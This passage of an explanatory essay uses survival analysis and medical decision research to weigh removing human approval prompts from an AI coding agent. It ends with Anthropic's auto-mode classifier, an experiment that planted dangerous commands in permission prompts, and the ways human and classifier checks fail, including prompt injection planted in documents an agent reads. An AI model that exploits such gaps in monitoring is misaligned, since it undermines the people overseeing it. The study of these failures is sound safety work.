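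A falling hazard creates the opposite problem, because it can be a mistake to stop as soon as expected harm exceeds benefit. Suppose the hazard is 0.01 an hour for the first ten hours, while the agent is learning its environment, and 0.001 after that. Expected harm exceeds benefit in the early hours, and the run only breaks even after about 31 hours. The team should either plan to run the agent for longer than that or not start the run.

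Stopping can also cause harm. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (2025) considers a drone whose operator receives a signal about its condition at regular intervals and must decide each time whether to call it back. The drone can crash on the way home as well as on the mission, and there is no point in aborting once the flight back would take longer than finishing the job. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

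### Does an agent's hazard rise or fall?

The best public data on this come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on tasks of different lengths. The data cover task failures, which are usually much less serious than harm, but they show how hard it is to tell whether a hazard is rising or falling.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a task is a long series of equal steps, each with the same chance of ending the attempt, success falls exponentially with the length of the task, measured by how long it takes a person. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The model predicts that the agent reaches 80% success on tasks about a third that long.

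Ord gave up the hypothesis of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, whose shape parameter k is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a falling one and above 1 for a rising one. His estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models and were about 0.37 for humans.

However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like these can't show that the hazard falls within a task. For example, if two equally common kinds of task have constant hazards of 0.5 and 0.05 an hour, the average hazard starts at 0.275. After four hours the agent has failed at most of the hard tasks, so most of the surviving runs are on easy ones. The average has then fallen to 0.11, even though the hazard within each task hasn't changed.

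Zhao avoids this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, a two-hour task is like two one-hour tasks in a row, so the chance of succeeding twice at the same one-hour task should match the success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises within a task, the success rate on two-hour tasks should be lower.

Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, there was evidence of a rising hazard for the five most capable models. The newer release is less clear. The evidence held for three of the five models Zhao could test using only pairs of runs that METR launched at different times, and for none of ten using only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Even a real rise could just mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. A team therefore shouldn't assume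 that an agent has become safer because it has behaved well for six hours, and it can't choose a stopping time from a published curve.

A team can estimate the hazard from its own logs instead. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps and fits a logistic regression with one row for each agent at each step. The regression estimates the chance that the event happens at a given step if it hasn't happened already. Each step has its own baseline, so the hazard can rise or fall freely. For harm, the team would still need repeated runs of similar tasks to separate a changing hazard from a changing mix of tasks.

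### Why harm isn't missing data

An agent that reaches step 20 without an event is *censored*, meaning that the event might have happened later, after observation stopped. A run that ended in harm should not be counted as censored when estimating how often the agent finishes its work, because the harm is a *competing event*, one that makes finishing impossible. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* explains that the event of interest can still happen after censoring but not after a competing event.

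Suppose a team starts 100 runs of an agent. In the first hour, 20 runs break something and stop. In the second hour, 60 of the remaining 80 finish. The agent finished 60% of its runs, but if the team treats the 20 stopped runs as missing data, it gets 60 out of 80, or 75%. In effect, the team is assuming that the stopped runs would have finished at the same rate as the others.

The error can be large in real data. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, studied 755 patients with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that often leads to blood cancer. In this group, 120 patients developed such a cancer and 199 died without one. Treating those deaths as missing data gives a 47.8% chance of blood cancer by age 40, while counting them as competing events gives 31.8%. In a group of breast cancer patients, only 25 of whom died of other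 causes, the two methods differed by one percentage point after 15 years.

A competing event can also make something harmful look protective. In *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) imagine a prostate cancer drug that instantly kills every patient by heart failure or stroke, so nobody who takes it dies of prostate cancer. They also discuss a real trial in which 26 of 125 patients on high-dose oestrogen died of prostate cancer, compared with 35 of 127 on placebo. Another 63 patients on oestrogen and 54 on placebo died of other causes, so 89 patients died in each group.

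An agent that wrecks its environment in the first minute of a run cannot leak an access token later, so a team that tracks only leaked tokens would record an improvement. Young and colleagues recommend reporting the effect on the competing event alongside the effect on the event of interest. A team should likewise publish the shares of all started runs that finished, caused harm or did neither by a fixed time. Young and colleagues also warn against comparing hazards late in a run, because the runs still going under one policy may differ from those still going under another.

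Sometimes the team wants to know how the agent would have done if the harm hadn't stopped it. In medicine, this usually means imagining patients who can't die of anything else, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* notes that the usual assumption, that the competing risks are independent, can't be tested. This is easier with software, because a team can rerun the task on a copy of the database, undo the deletion, and let the agent carry on.

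### Prolonging a treatment after a heart attack

Doctors face a well-studied decision with the same structure as the team's. After a heart attack, patients usually take aspirin and a second drug that reduces blood clotting, a combination called dual antiplatelet therapy. A year later, doctors must decide whether to continue it. Continuing prevents some heart attacks and strokes but causes some serious bleeding.

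Pasea, Chung and colleagues (2017), in *Personalising the decision for prolonged dual antiplatelet therapy*, first estimated patients' risks without prolonged therapy. They took English health records from 2000 to 2010, when few patients continued the therapy beyond a year, and followed people who had survived that long. Using 12,694 patients from the south of England, they built separate models for the risk of a cardiovascular event (a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease) and the risk of major bleeding. The models used facts a doctor would have on file, such as age, smoking and earlier strokes.

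They then tested the models on 5,613 patients from the north. Given two patients, the cardiovascular model assigned the higher risk to the one who had an event sooner about 75% of the time; for the bleeding model, the figure was about 72%. Over three years, 16.5% of the northern patients had a cardiovascular event and 1.7% had a major bleed.

Pasea and colleagues couldn't tell from these records what continuing the treatment would do, so they used results from PEGASUS-TIMI 54, a randomised trial in which the drug ticagrelor multiplied the risk of cardiovascular events by 0.84 and the risk of major bleeding by 1.75. They applied these factors to the patients' own risks. For example, the highest-risk group had a 46.7% chance of a cardiovascular event over three years. Reducing that risk by 16% would prevent an average of 249 events per 10,000 patients a year.

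| Risk group | Cardiovascular events prevented per 10,000 a year | Major bleeds caused per 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 28 | 9 |
| Low | 34 | 26 |
| High | 92 | 36 |
| Highest | 249 | 134 |
| Everyone | 89 | 42 |

Subtracting one column from the other row by row would be a mistake, because Pasea and colleagues formed the groups separately for each outcome. The patients most likely to bleed aren't necessarily the ones most likely to have a heart attack. To find out who benefits, the researchers had to compare both risks in the same person.

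When a bleed and a cardiovascular event counted equally, 93.5% of patients had a positive net benefit. The share was 63% when avoiding a bleed counted twice as much, and 99.1% when preventing a cardiovascular event did.

The trial's factors explain why the share moves so much. Treatment cuts cardiovascular risk by 16% and raises bleeding risk by 75%, so with equal weights a patient gains if their cardiovascular risk is more than 4.7 times their bleeding risk. Doubling the weight on bleeding raises this threshold to 9.4. The ratio across all patients was about 9.7, so a typical patient is close to the higher threshold.

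The estimate of harm is also less certain than it looks in the table. The factor of 1.75 comes from comparing everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to placebo, including people who stopped taking their pills. Among those who kept taking them, the trial's factor was 2.32, which would raise the number of bleeds in the highest-risk group from 134 to 236.

Pasea and colleagues also assumed that the drug has the same relative effect on everyone. *Efficacy and safety with ticagrelor in patients with prior myocardial infarction* (Dellborg, Bonaca and colleagues, 2019), a later analysis of the trial, gives some reason to doubt this. Among patients who met the European conditions for the drug, which mostly concern how recently they had their heart attack or stopped earlier treatment, ticagrelor cut the rate of cardiovascular events by 20%. Among the other 3,333 patients, it did not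 change that rate but still roughly doubled major bleeding. The difference in benefit could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and regulators defined the groups after the trial.

Pasea and colleagues treated death as censoring, which probably makes their risk estimates somewhat too high, especially for the sickest patients. AstraZeneca, which makes ticagrelor, helped fund both analyses.

### The same steps for a coding agent

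Suppose the team wants to know which kinds of task its agent may do without prompts. The benefit event is a task that is finished on time but would have been late with the prompts on. The harm event is an incident that takes someone at least a day to repair.

The team's records from the months with prompts supply the baseline risks, which here vary with the type of task instead of the type of patient. Then it needs the effect of the change. Say that removing the prompts prevents 30% of late tasks and causes 50% more incidents. All of these numbers are invented, and the table is per 1,000 tasks:

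| Task type | Late, with prompts | Incidents, with prompts | Late tasks prevented | Incidents caused | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 50 | 0.4 | 15 | 0.2 | 75 |
| Bug fixes | 200 | 4 | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| Library upgrades | 300 | 12 | 90 | 6 | 15 |
| Database changes | 400 | 40 | 120 | 20 | 6 |

The break-even weight is the number of late tasks one incident would have to equal for the change's benefit and harm to cancel out. If the team thinks an incident is as bad as 10 late tasks, it should remove the prompts for everything except database changes. At a weight of 20, it should keep them for library upgrades too.

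Database changes get stuck most often, so they have the most to gain from removing the prompts, but they are still the worst candidates because mistakes in them do the most damage. A team that pooled all the task types would miss this. With equal numbers of each type and a weight of 10, removing the prompts everywhere gains the equivalent of avoiding less than one late task per 1,000, compared with about 21 if the team removes them only for the other three types.

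The biggest gap in this analogy is that the team has no trial. Pasea and colleagues took their factors from an experiment with 21,162 patients, but the team's 30% and 50% have no such support. The team can't estimate these figures by comparing developers who chose to switch the prompts off with developers who didn't, since the two groups probably do different work. It could randomise its own tasks, but incidents are so rare that reliably detecting a rise from 4 to 6 per 1,000 would take about 19,500 tasks with prompts and as many without.

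The estimates would also go out of date quickly. One of Pasea and colleagues' example patients looked suitable for treatment under every weighting based on the facts at discharge. Based on the facts a year later, the same patient looked suitable only if preventing cardiovascular events mattered more than avoiding bleeds. A new AI model may arrive every few months and can change both the baseline risks and the effect of removing prompts. A team should at least recheck its figures each time and treat incident counts from an old model as weak evidence about a new one.

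An agent's risk of causing harm also differs from a patient's risk of bleeding because attackers can respond to the oversight policy. If only documentation tasks run unwatched, someone who wants to hijack the agent has a reason to plant instructions in the documents it reads. The rate of 0.4 incidents per 1,000 tasks comes from a period when attackers had less reason to do this, so the true rate could be many times higher after the change. Incidents are also less independent than bleeds in different patients, because copies of an agent share the same flaws.

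### Choosing the weights

The team has to decide how many late tasks are as bad as one incident, and this is a value judgement that data cannot settle. Putting a dollar figure on a harm, such as $5,000, requires the same judgement. The reasonable course is to vary the weight openly and show where the answer changes, as Pasea and colleagues did with their three percentages.

Hamasaki and colleagues have a systematic way to do this. They sort patients by everything that happened to them, from the best overall outcome to the worst, and give each category a grade from 0 to 100. One of their examples is a trial of two antibiotics, doripenem and levofloxacin, with 374 patients on each. Taken one at a time, the outcomes point in different directions. Treatment failed in 81 patients on doripenem and 113 on levofloxacin, but doripenem had more infectious complications (23 against 5) and more serious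 side effects (25 against 14). Counting the bad events in each patient gives:

| Outcome | Doripenem | Levofloxacin |
|---|---|---|
| No bad events | 263 | 253 |
| One | 93 | 111 |
| Two | 16 | 9 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |
| Death | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a patient with no bad events gets a grade of 100 and a patient who dies gets 0. If a patient with one event gets 60 and a patient with two gets 40, doripenem has the higher average by about half a point. If those grades are 80 and 60, levofloxacin's average is slightly higher. With the grade for two events fixed at 60, levofloxacin moves ahead when the grade for one event passes 79. Hamasaki and colleagues use the term "tipping boundary" for the line between grades that favour one treatment and grades that favour the other. Here the differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance, whatever the grades.

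The break-even weights for the coding agent are a tipping boundary of the same kind. They are useful because people who disagree about the weight can still agree about the decision. Anyone who considers one incident as bad as 7 to 14 late tasks will make the same choice for all four types.

But a break-even weight is a ratio, so it is unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If the team happens to see no extra incidents in its documentation tasks, the break-even weight is infinite, which reflects the size of the sample more than the safety of the tasks. Shaffer and Watterberg (2006), in *Joint distribution approaches to simultaneously quantifying benefit and risk*, recommend plotting the difference in benefit against the difference in risk, with a region around the estimate to show the uncertainty. Each weight is then a straight line through the origin. If the whole region lies on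 one side of the line, the decision is fairly well supported at that weight. If the line cuts through the region, the team needs more data or a better reason to go ahead.

It also matters whose weights these are. A heart patient who chooses to continue treatment gets both the protection and the risk of bleeding, but much of the harm from a coding agent falls on people outside the team making the decision. The team should therefore include the weights its customers would probably choose. If those weights lead to a different decision than its own, the team should ask the customers before it switches the prompts off.

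## How many cases get worse when the average improves?

Suppose the team does run a trial. For a few months it decides at random whether each task runs with the approval prompts or without them, and it counts a task as a success if the agent finishes on time and breaks nothing. With the prompts, 70% of tasks succeed. Without them, 80% do. (These numbers are invented too.)

The extension raised the share of tasks that went well by ten percentage points, but it may have made some tasks go worse. Removing the prompts might have rescued 10% of tasks and spoiled none, or rescued 30% and spoiled 20%. The *fraction worse off* is the share of cases that would have gone well without the extension and go badly with it. The team can't find this fraction by inspecting the finished tasks because, although it can see when one task brings both a benefit and a harm, it can't see how a spoiled task would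 have gone with the prompts on.

### Two results for every task

Statisticians describe this problem with *potential outcomes*. Each task has two, Y(0) without the extension and Y(1) with it, and each is 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The team sees only the outcome under the setting it used.

If h is the fraction worse off, the trial's two success rates determine everything else:

| Type of task | With the prompts | Without the prompts | Share of tasks |
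|---|---|---|---|
| Fine either way | Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.70 − h |
| Rescued | Fails | Succeeds | 0.10 + h |
| Spoiled | Succeeds | Fails | h |
| Lost either way | Fails | Fails | 0.20 − h |

Peña (2023), in *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies*, sorts patients into the same four types and notes that the average effect is the share who benefit minus the share harmed. Here that is (0.10 + h) − h, so h cancels out. The trial therefore measures the difference between the shares of rescued and spoiled tasks, not either share alone. Running it for longer would only make the 70% and 80% estimates more precise.

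Since no share can be negative, h must lie between 0 and 0.20. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that data can determine the exact fraction worse off only in degenerate cases, where in every group of similar cases at least one of the two options has a certain result. If every task failed with the prompts on, for example, no task could do worse with them off. Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen (2023), in *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit*, make the same point about outcomes with several grades and add that people commonly misunderstand it.

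### How tight can the limits be?

Kallus's limits come from the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, a general fact about joint probabilities. The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of the less likely one, or lower than the sum of their chances minus 1. For example, if one thing happens 70% of the time and another 50%, both must happen at least 20% of the time.

A spoiled task is one that would succeed without the extension and fails with it. Call the two success rates μ0 (without the extension) and μ1 (with it). The two chances are then μ0 and 1 − μ1, and their sum minus 1 is μ0 − μ1. So

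max(0, μ0 − μ1) ≤ fraction worse off ≤ min(μ0, 1 − μ1)

If the team knows something about each task beforehand, it can calculate these limits for each group of similar tasks and then average them, weighting each group by its size. The lower limit is the average fall in success rate, with groups whose rate doesn't fall counted as zero. The upper limit is the average of min(μ0, 1 − μ1). Kallus shows that these are the tightest limits that the data and the recorded features allow.

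Suppose 75% of the team's tasks are routine and 25% are hard:

| | Share of tasks | Success with prompts | Success without prompts | Worse off, within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 75% | 90% | 86% | 4–14% |
| Hard | 25% | 10% | 62% | 0–10% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 80% | 3–13% |

The totals are the same as before, but now the fraction worse off can't be zero. The success rate on routine tasks falls by four percentage points, so at least 4% of them, or 3% of all tasks, must have gone from success to failure. The upper limit on the fraction worse off drops from 20% to 0.75 × 14% + 0.25 × 10% = 13%.

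The split also gives the team a better option, which is to remove the prompts only for hard tasks. Then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 62% = 83% of tasks succeed, and at most 2.5% do worse than with the prompts on everywhere. The success rate is three points higher than if the team removed the prompts everywhere, and far fewer tasks can end up worse off.

To reliably detect a fall from 90% to 86%, the team would need about 1,000 routine tasks with prompts and another 1,000 without. It should also choose the groups before looking at the results. If it splits the data twenty ways, some group will probably show a fall by chance, and a lower bound that counts only falls will then be too high.

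Kallus's reanalysis of a French experiment shows how much the bounds on harm depend on what people record. Unemployed people in the experiment received standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share who find work within six months. Without personal details, the lower bound on the share made worse off was zero. With details recorded before the programme, it was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must lose from the change.

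The upper bound on the share of cases that get worse can stay very high even when the average improves. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) examines a rule that makes borrowers repay on a fixed structure. As many as 72% of borrowers could be worse off under the rule, although the lower bound is only a few percent. If each borrower keeps the same rank among borrowers under both arrangements, around 90% gain on one of the paper's outcomes. That assumption narrows the range a lot, but no trial can test it.

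### When people choose for themselves

Without a trial, a team has only data on developers who chose their own settings. Gabriel and colleagues show that such data alone can never prove that anyone was harmed when developers who chose different settings may also differ in ways nobody recorded.

Peña narrows the range by having the analyst estimate roughly how high and low survival might be in the unrecorded groups. In an invented example, a clean trial would put the share harmed by a treatment between 0 and 12%, but data on people who chose for themselves whether to take it allow anything up to 22%. The analyst's estimates can reduce that upper limit to 18%.

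Records of what people choose for themselves are much more useful when combined with a trial. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reanalyse an invented example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl. In the example, a treatment reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points on average, but 21% of all the men die because of it and would otherwise have lived. When Sarvet and Stensrud split the men by what they would have chosen, the treatment reduces deaths by 70 percentage points among those who would have taken it and raises them by the same amount among those who would have declined it.

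A team can collect this information with little effort by asking each developer, before the random draw, whether they would have switched the prompts off for that task. If developers are good at spotting the tasks that need watching, their answers will separate the tasks that gain from those that lose. If they aren't, the team will know not to leave the choice to them.

### What is the expected value of one task?

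In the trial, removing the prompts lowered the success rate on routine tasks from 90% to 86%. That is an average over tasks that look alike in everything the team measured, so nobody knows how removing the prompts would affect a particular task.

The average that applies to a task can change when the team measures something new. Suppose half of the routine tasks have good automated tests. Without the prompts, their success rate rises from 92% to 94%, while the rate for the other half falls from 88% to 78%. The overall rate for routine tasks still falls from 90% to 86%. But if the current task has good tests, the expected effect of removing the prompts changes from a loss of four points to a gain of two, although the task itself is the same.

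*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "harm". *Interventionist harm* means choosing the option with the worse expected result for people with the same relevant features. *Counterfactual harm* means that a person's result is worse than it would have been under the other option. By the first definition, removing the prompts harms every routine task, because it lowers the odds of success for all of them. By the second, it harms only the 4–14% of routine tasks that it spoils, and nobody can identify which ones.

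Rerunning the task under both settings on a copy of its environment is well worth doing, but it doesn't fully solve the problem because an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Ten runs under each setting might give nine successes with the prompts and six without. The team then has two success rates for that task, which is a very fine grouping, but still not one fixed result for each setting. The human part is also hard to repeat, since a developer who has already seen a command won't react to it the same way again.

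### The case for counting the fraction worse off

An average effect can hide how many people are harmed. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares two treatments with the same average effect. One harms nobody, and the other leaves 10% of patients worse off than if they had not been treated, but helps correspondingly more of the others. Many doctors would prefer the first. Kallus similarly argues that a change with no average effect can't fairly be called harmless if it helps some users and hurts as many others.

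By the principle of "first, do no harm", a spoiled case should count for more than a rescued one. If an agent breaks a customer's working booking system, that customer has a complaint that someone whose system was already broken, and stayed broken, doesn't have. Fixing a different customer's system doesn't resolve that complaint.

Let w be how many rescued cases it takes to make up for one spoiled case. The extension is worthwhile if the share rescued is more than w times the share spoiled. Since the share rescued equals the average gain plus h, the test becomes

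average gain > (w − 1) × h

If w is 1, h cancels out and the decision depends only on the average, but if w is above 1, the decision also depends on h, which the trial can't measure. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) derives the same kind of dependence and shows that weighting losses more heavily biases the best policy towards inaction.

Anyone who uses this rule has to account for the link between benefit and harm. In Peña's example, treatment raises survival from 12% to 42%, and a death caused by treatment counts 1.5 times as much as a life saved. The share of patients saved must therefore exceed the share killed by exactly 0.30. If h is the share killed, which lies between 0 and 0.12, the net benefit is 0.30 − 0.5h, or between 0.24 and 0.30. Peña gives a wider range of 0.12 to 0.42 by pairing the most harm with the least benefit and the least harm with the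 most benefit, but neither pair can occur.

### The case against

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the whole approach "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a policy that maximises anything other than survival will in general let more people die. They also object that nobody could check whether such a policy had worked, because that would require knowing each patient's unseen result.

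Without the missing number, the analyst also has a lot of discretion. Suppose the team must choose between removing the prompts everywhere and keeping them everywhere, and sets w at 2. The net benefit of removing them is then 10 − h points. Since h is between 3 and 13, the net benefit is between −3 and +7. A team that wants the best worst case keeps the prompts. A team that wants to minimise its largest possible regret removes them, because removing them could lose at most 3 points, while keeping them could forgo as many as 7. Sarvet and Stensrud list both rules as respectable ways to decide under uncertainty, and more data won't make the two rules equivalent.

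The rule can recommend the worse option. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who must shoot at themselves with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. The seven-chamber gun is obviously better. But if the two spins are independent, switching to it "saves" the person with probability 6/42 and "kills" them with probability 5/42. If a death caused by switching counts twice as much as a life saved, the rule recommends the six-chamber gun.

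Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast this with two snakebite antidotes. One fails in people with a certain gene, who make up a sixth of the population, and the other fails in people with a different gene, who make up a seventh. The arithmetic is the same, but switching antidotes would kill particular people who would otherwise have lived, so giving their deaths extra weight is at least understandable. They suggest averaging over pure luck first and applying the extra weight only to differences between people.

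An agent's success depends on both luck and lasting differences between tasks. If all hard tasks were alike, and the results with and without prompts were independent, removing the prompts would spoil 10% × 38% = 3.8% of them. A team that gave spoiled tasks a weight of 15 would therefore keep the prompts, even though removing them raises every hard task's chance of success from 10% to 62%. Extra weight makes more sense if, for example, the agent reliably ruins tasks that involve one old billing system.

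Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, find another problem when there are three options and outcomes come in grades. They invent three ways to treat latent tuberculosis, with six possible outcomes ranked from death (1) to a cure without side effects (6):

| Option | Outcomes, with rank |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
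| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multi-drug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. A doctor who always switches when at least as many patients gain as lose could therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment by the same rule.

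The circle arises because the rule counts winners and losers but not how much each wins or loses. Giving every outcome a value and comparing averages removes the circle, although Sawant and Stensrud show that suitable values can put the three options in any order. They accept that the two approaches agree when outcomes are yes-or-no and weights are equal. But a team choosing between prompts, an automated check and no check at all could get a circular ranking if the damage ranges from a lost file to a lost database.

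### Is weighting harm incoherent?

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) prove that such preferences can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that the preferences apply to the whole situation, including what would have happened otherwise. Choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment then differs from choosing them over weak ones, so there is no circular preference. A single rule that ranks all the options together always gives a consistent ranking, but the order of two options may depend on the third.

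Koch and colleagues answer the roulette example by applying its numbers to a courtroom. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would if the judge imposed cash bail. If the two results are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge who gives more weight to harm that the court causes could reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy, because averaging over luck first can lead to opposite recommendations depending on how the same payoffs are written.

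The underlying disagreement is partly about whether each case has a fixed result under each option. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a compromise that keeps counterfactuals but drops the assumption that everything is determined in advance. This seems right for AI agents, whose results vary from run to run.

Koch and colleagues answer the charge of incoherence well, but the number of cases that get worse is still unknown. They report that data can determine a rule's expected value only if the rule adds up separate scores for each potential outcome, and that with two options, every such rule makes the same choices as some ordinary rule that ignores the result of the option not taken. So if a team is choosing between two settings and its extra weight on harm changes the decision in a way no ordinary rule could, the decision depends on something the data can't determine.

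### Both views on the same tasks

In the team's example, the two sides disagree much less once the tasks are split. The table shows how much weight the team could give spoiled tasks before each extension stops being clearly worthwhile.

| Remove the prompts for | Average gain, in points | Worse off | Worthwhile at any weight below | Not worthwhile at any weight above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, without the split | 10 | 0–20% | 1.5 | No such weight |
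| All tasks, with the split | 10 | 3–13% | 1.77 | 4.33 |
| Hard tasks only | 13 | 0–2.5% | 6.2 | No such weight |

Someone who cares only about the average would remove the prompts for hard tasks and keep them for routine ones. So would someone who counts a spoiled task five times as heavily as a rescued one, a weight of 5. Removing the prompts for routine tasks lowers the average, so it fails the test at any weight of 1 or more. The two approaches lead to different decisions only if the weight is above 6.2 or the team can't treat hard and routine tasks differently.

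The team should therefore look for groups that lose before it argues about weights. Sarvet and Stensrud's rejoinder gives a general reason. They prove that data from a trial alone show that some individuals are harmed exactly when they show that the average falls in the whole population. If the data also include records of people's own choices, they show that some individuals are harmed exactly when they show that the average falls in some measurable group. In the example, the lower bound of 3% comes entirely from the routine tasks, and comparing averages would have found the same problem.

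The upper bound is still useful as a warning. If up to 13% of tasks could be worse off and a spoiled task might mean a lost database, the team should find out more before it extends anything. It also matters whether the spoiled tasks are spread evenly across customers. A customer who sends the agent a hundred tasks probably comes out ahead if 80 succeed instead of 70, even if a few of the 20 failures would have succeeded before. If the spoiled tasks all belong to one customer, that customer gets no share of the gain and may never have agreed to the risk. But the team can check for this by recording which customer sent each task and comparing each customer's success rates with and without the prompts.

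## Does removing routine human approval do more good than harm?

The trial with and without prompts is an invented example. The nearest real evidence comes from Anthropic, which spent several months in 2026 comparing manual approval in Claude Code with *auto mode*. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and is meant to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts.

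### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what, and they worked in a test environment rather than on their own code. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, without running anything dangerous, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

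The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The usual explanation for the decline is *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve so much. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue can't explain all the misses, because even fresh testers let 83% of the dangerous commands through. Asking people less often might therefore bring the catch rate back to only 17%. The decline may also have other causes. For example, testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

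Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts (Anthropic reported 93% in March), but they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. A plan is written in ordinary language and contains a real decision, which probably makes people more willing to read it. But users can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't mean they would notice a dangerous one.

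### What does a second judge add?

Anthropic also compared the two checks command by command. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Together with the totals, these counts give the full joint table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
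| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a team keeps both human approval and the classifier, and lets either one stop a command, together they stop 943 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, so adding human approval stops only six more.

If people and the classifier had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught 6 (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier stopped. So the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. If all the commands were different, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if many testers saw the same few, the 116 misses could come from only two or three commands.

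Under the made-up figures used earlier, a check that catches less than about 7% of harmful commands isn't worth running, however high the risk. A person who sees only what the classifier lets through catches 5%, which is below that threshold, but there are so few cases that the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

How the checks are combined matters much more than the extra 0.6 points. Suppose the classifier only raises a warning and the person makes the final decision. If the warning changed nobody's mind, this setup would stop only the 137 commands (13%) that both objected to. A warning would surely make some people look harder, but a team that lets a tired reviewer overrule the classifier could lose most of its protection.

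*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains why adding a second judge can help a lot or hardly at all. The benefit depends on the second judge's *marginal value*, which is the value of the information in its opinion to someone who already knows the first judge's.

In one example, a disease affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both examine the patient and flag the disease, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 83.1%, which justifies treatment even though one flag alone might not.

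The benefit shrinks when both judges rely on the same clues. Amin and colleagues measure this with an *overlap coefficient* λ, which is the share of the second judge's clues that the first already has. They measure the quality of a judgement by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. They mostly consider an AI system advising a person, but the formula works just as well with the person second. If the classifier's precision is C and the person's is P, the person adds

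(1 − λ)² ÷ (1/P − λ²/C)

Suppose C is 4 and P is 1. The person adds the full 1 if the two share no clues, but only 0.27 if they share half and 0.05 if they share 80%, because the person gives one overall verdict that mixes the new clues with the old.

In Anthropic's experiment, a tester looking at a command had little information that the classifier lacked. A developer working on their own code knows more, such as which folder holds the only copy of something. The testers lacked most of this knowledge, so the experiment probably understates what an attentive owner of the code could add. But Anthropic has since given the classifier more of this context, including whether a code repository is public.

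Amin and colleagues also model people who treat overlapping opinions as independent. Such people can make worse decisions with an AI system's advice than without it, because they count the same evidence twice. A reviewer who thinks "the classifier passed it and it looks fine to me, so it must be safe" could be making this mistake.

### Can we trust the 13.6% and the 89%?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and chose the dangerous commands, so some scepticism is reasonable. In an August 2026 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. His main worry is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

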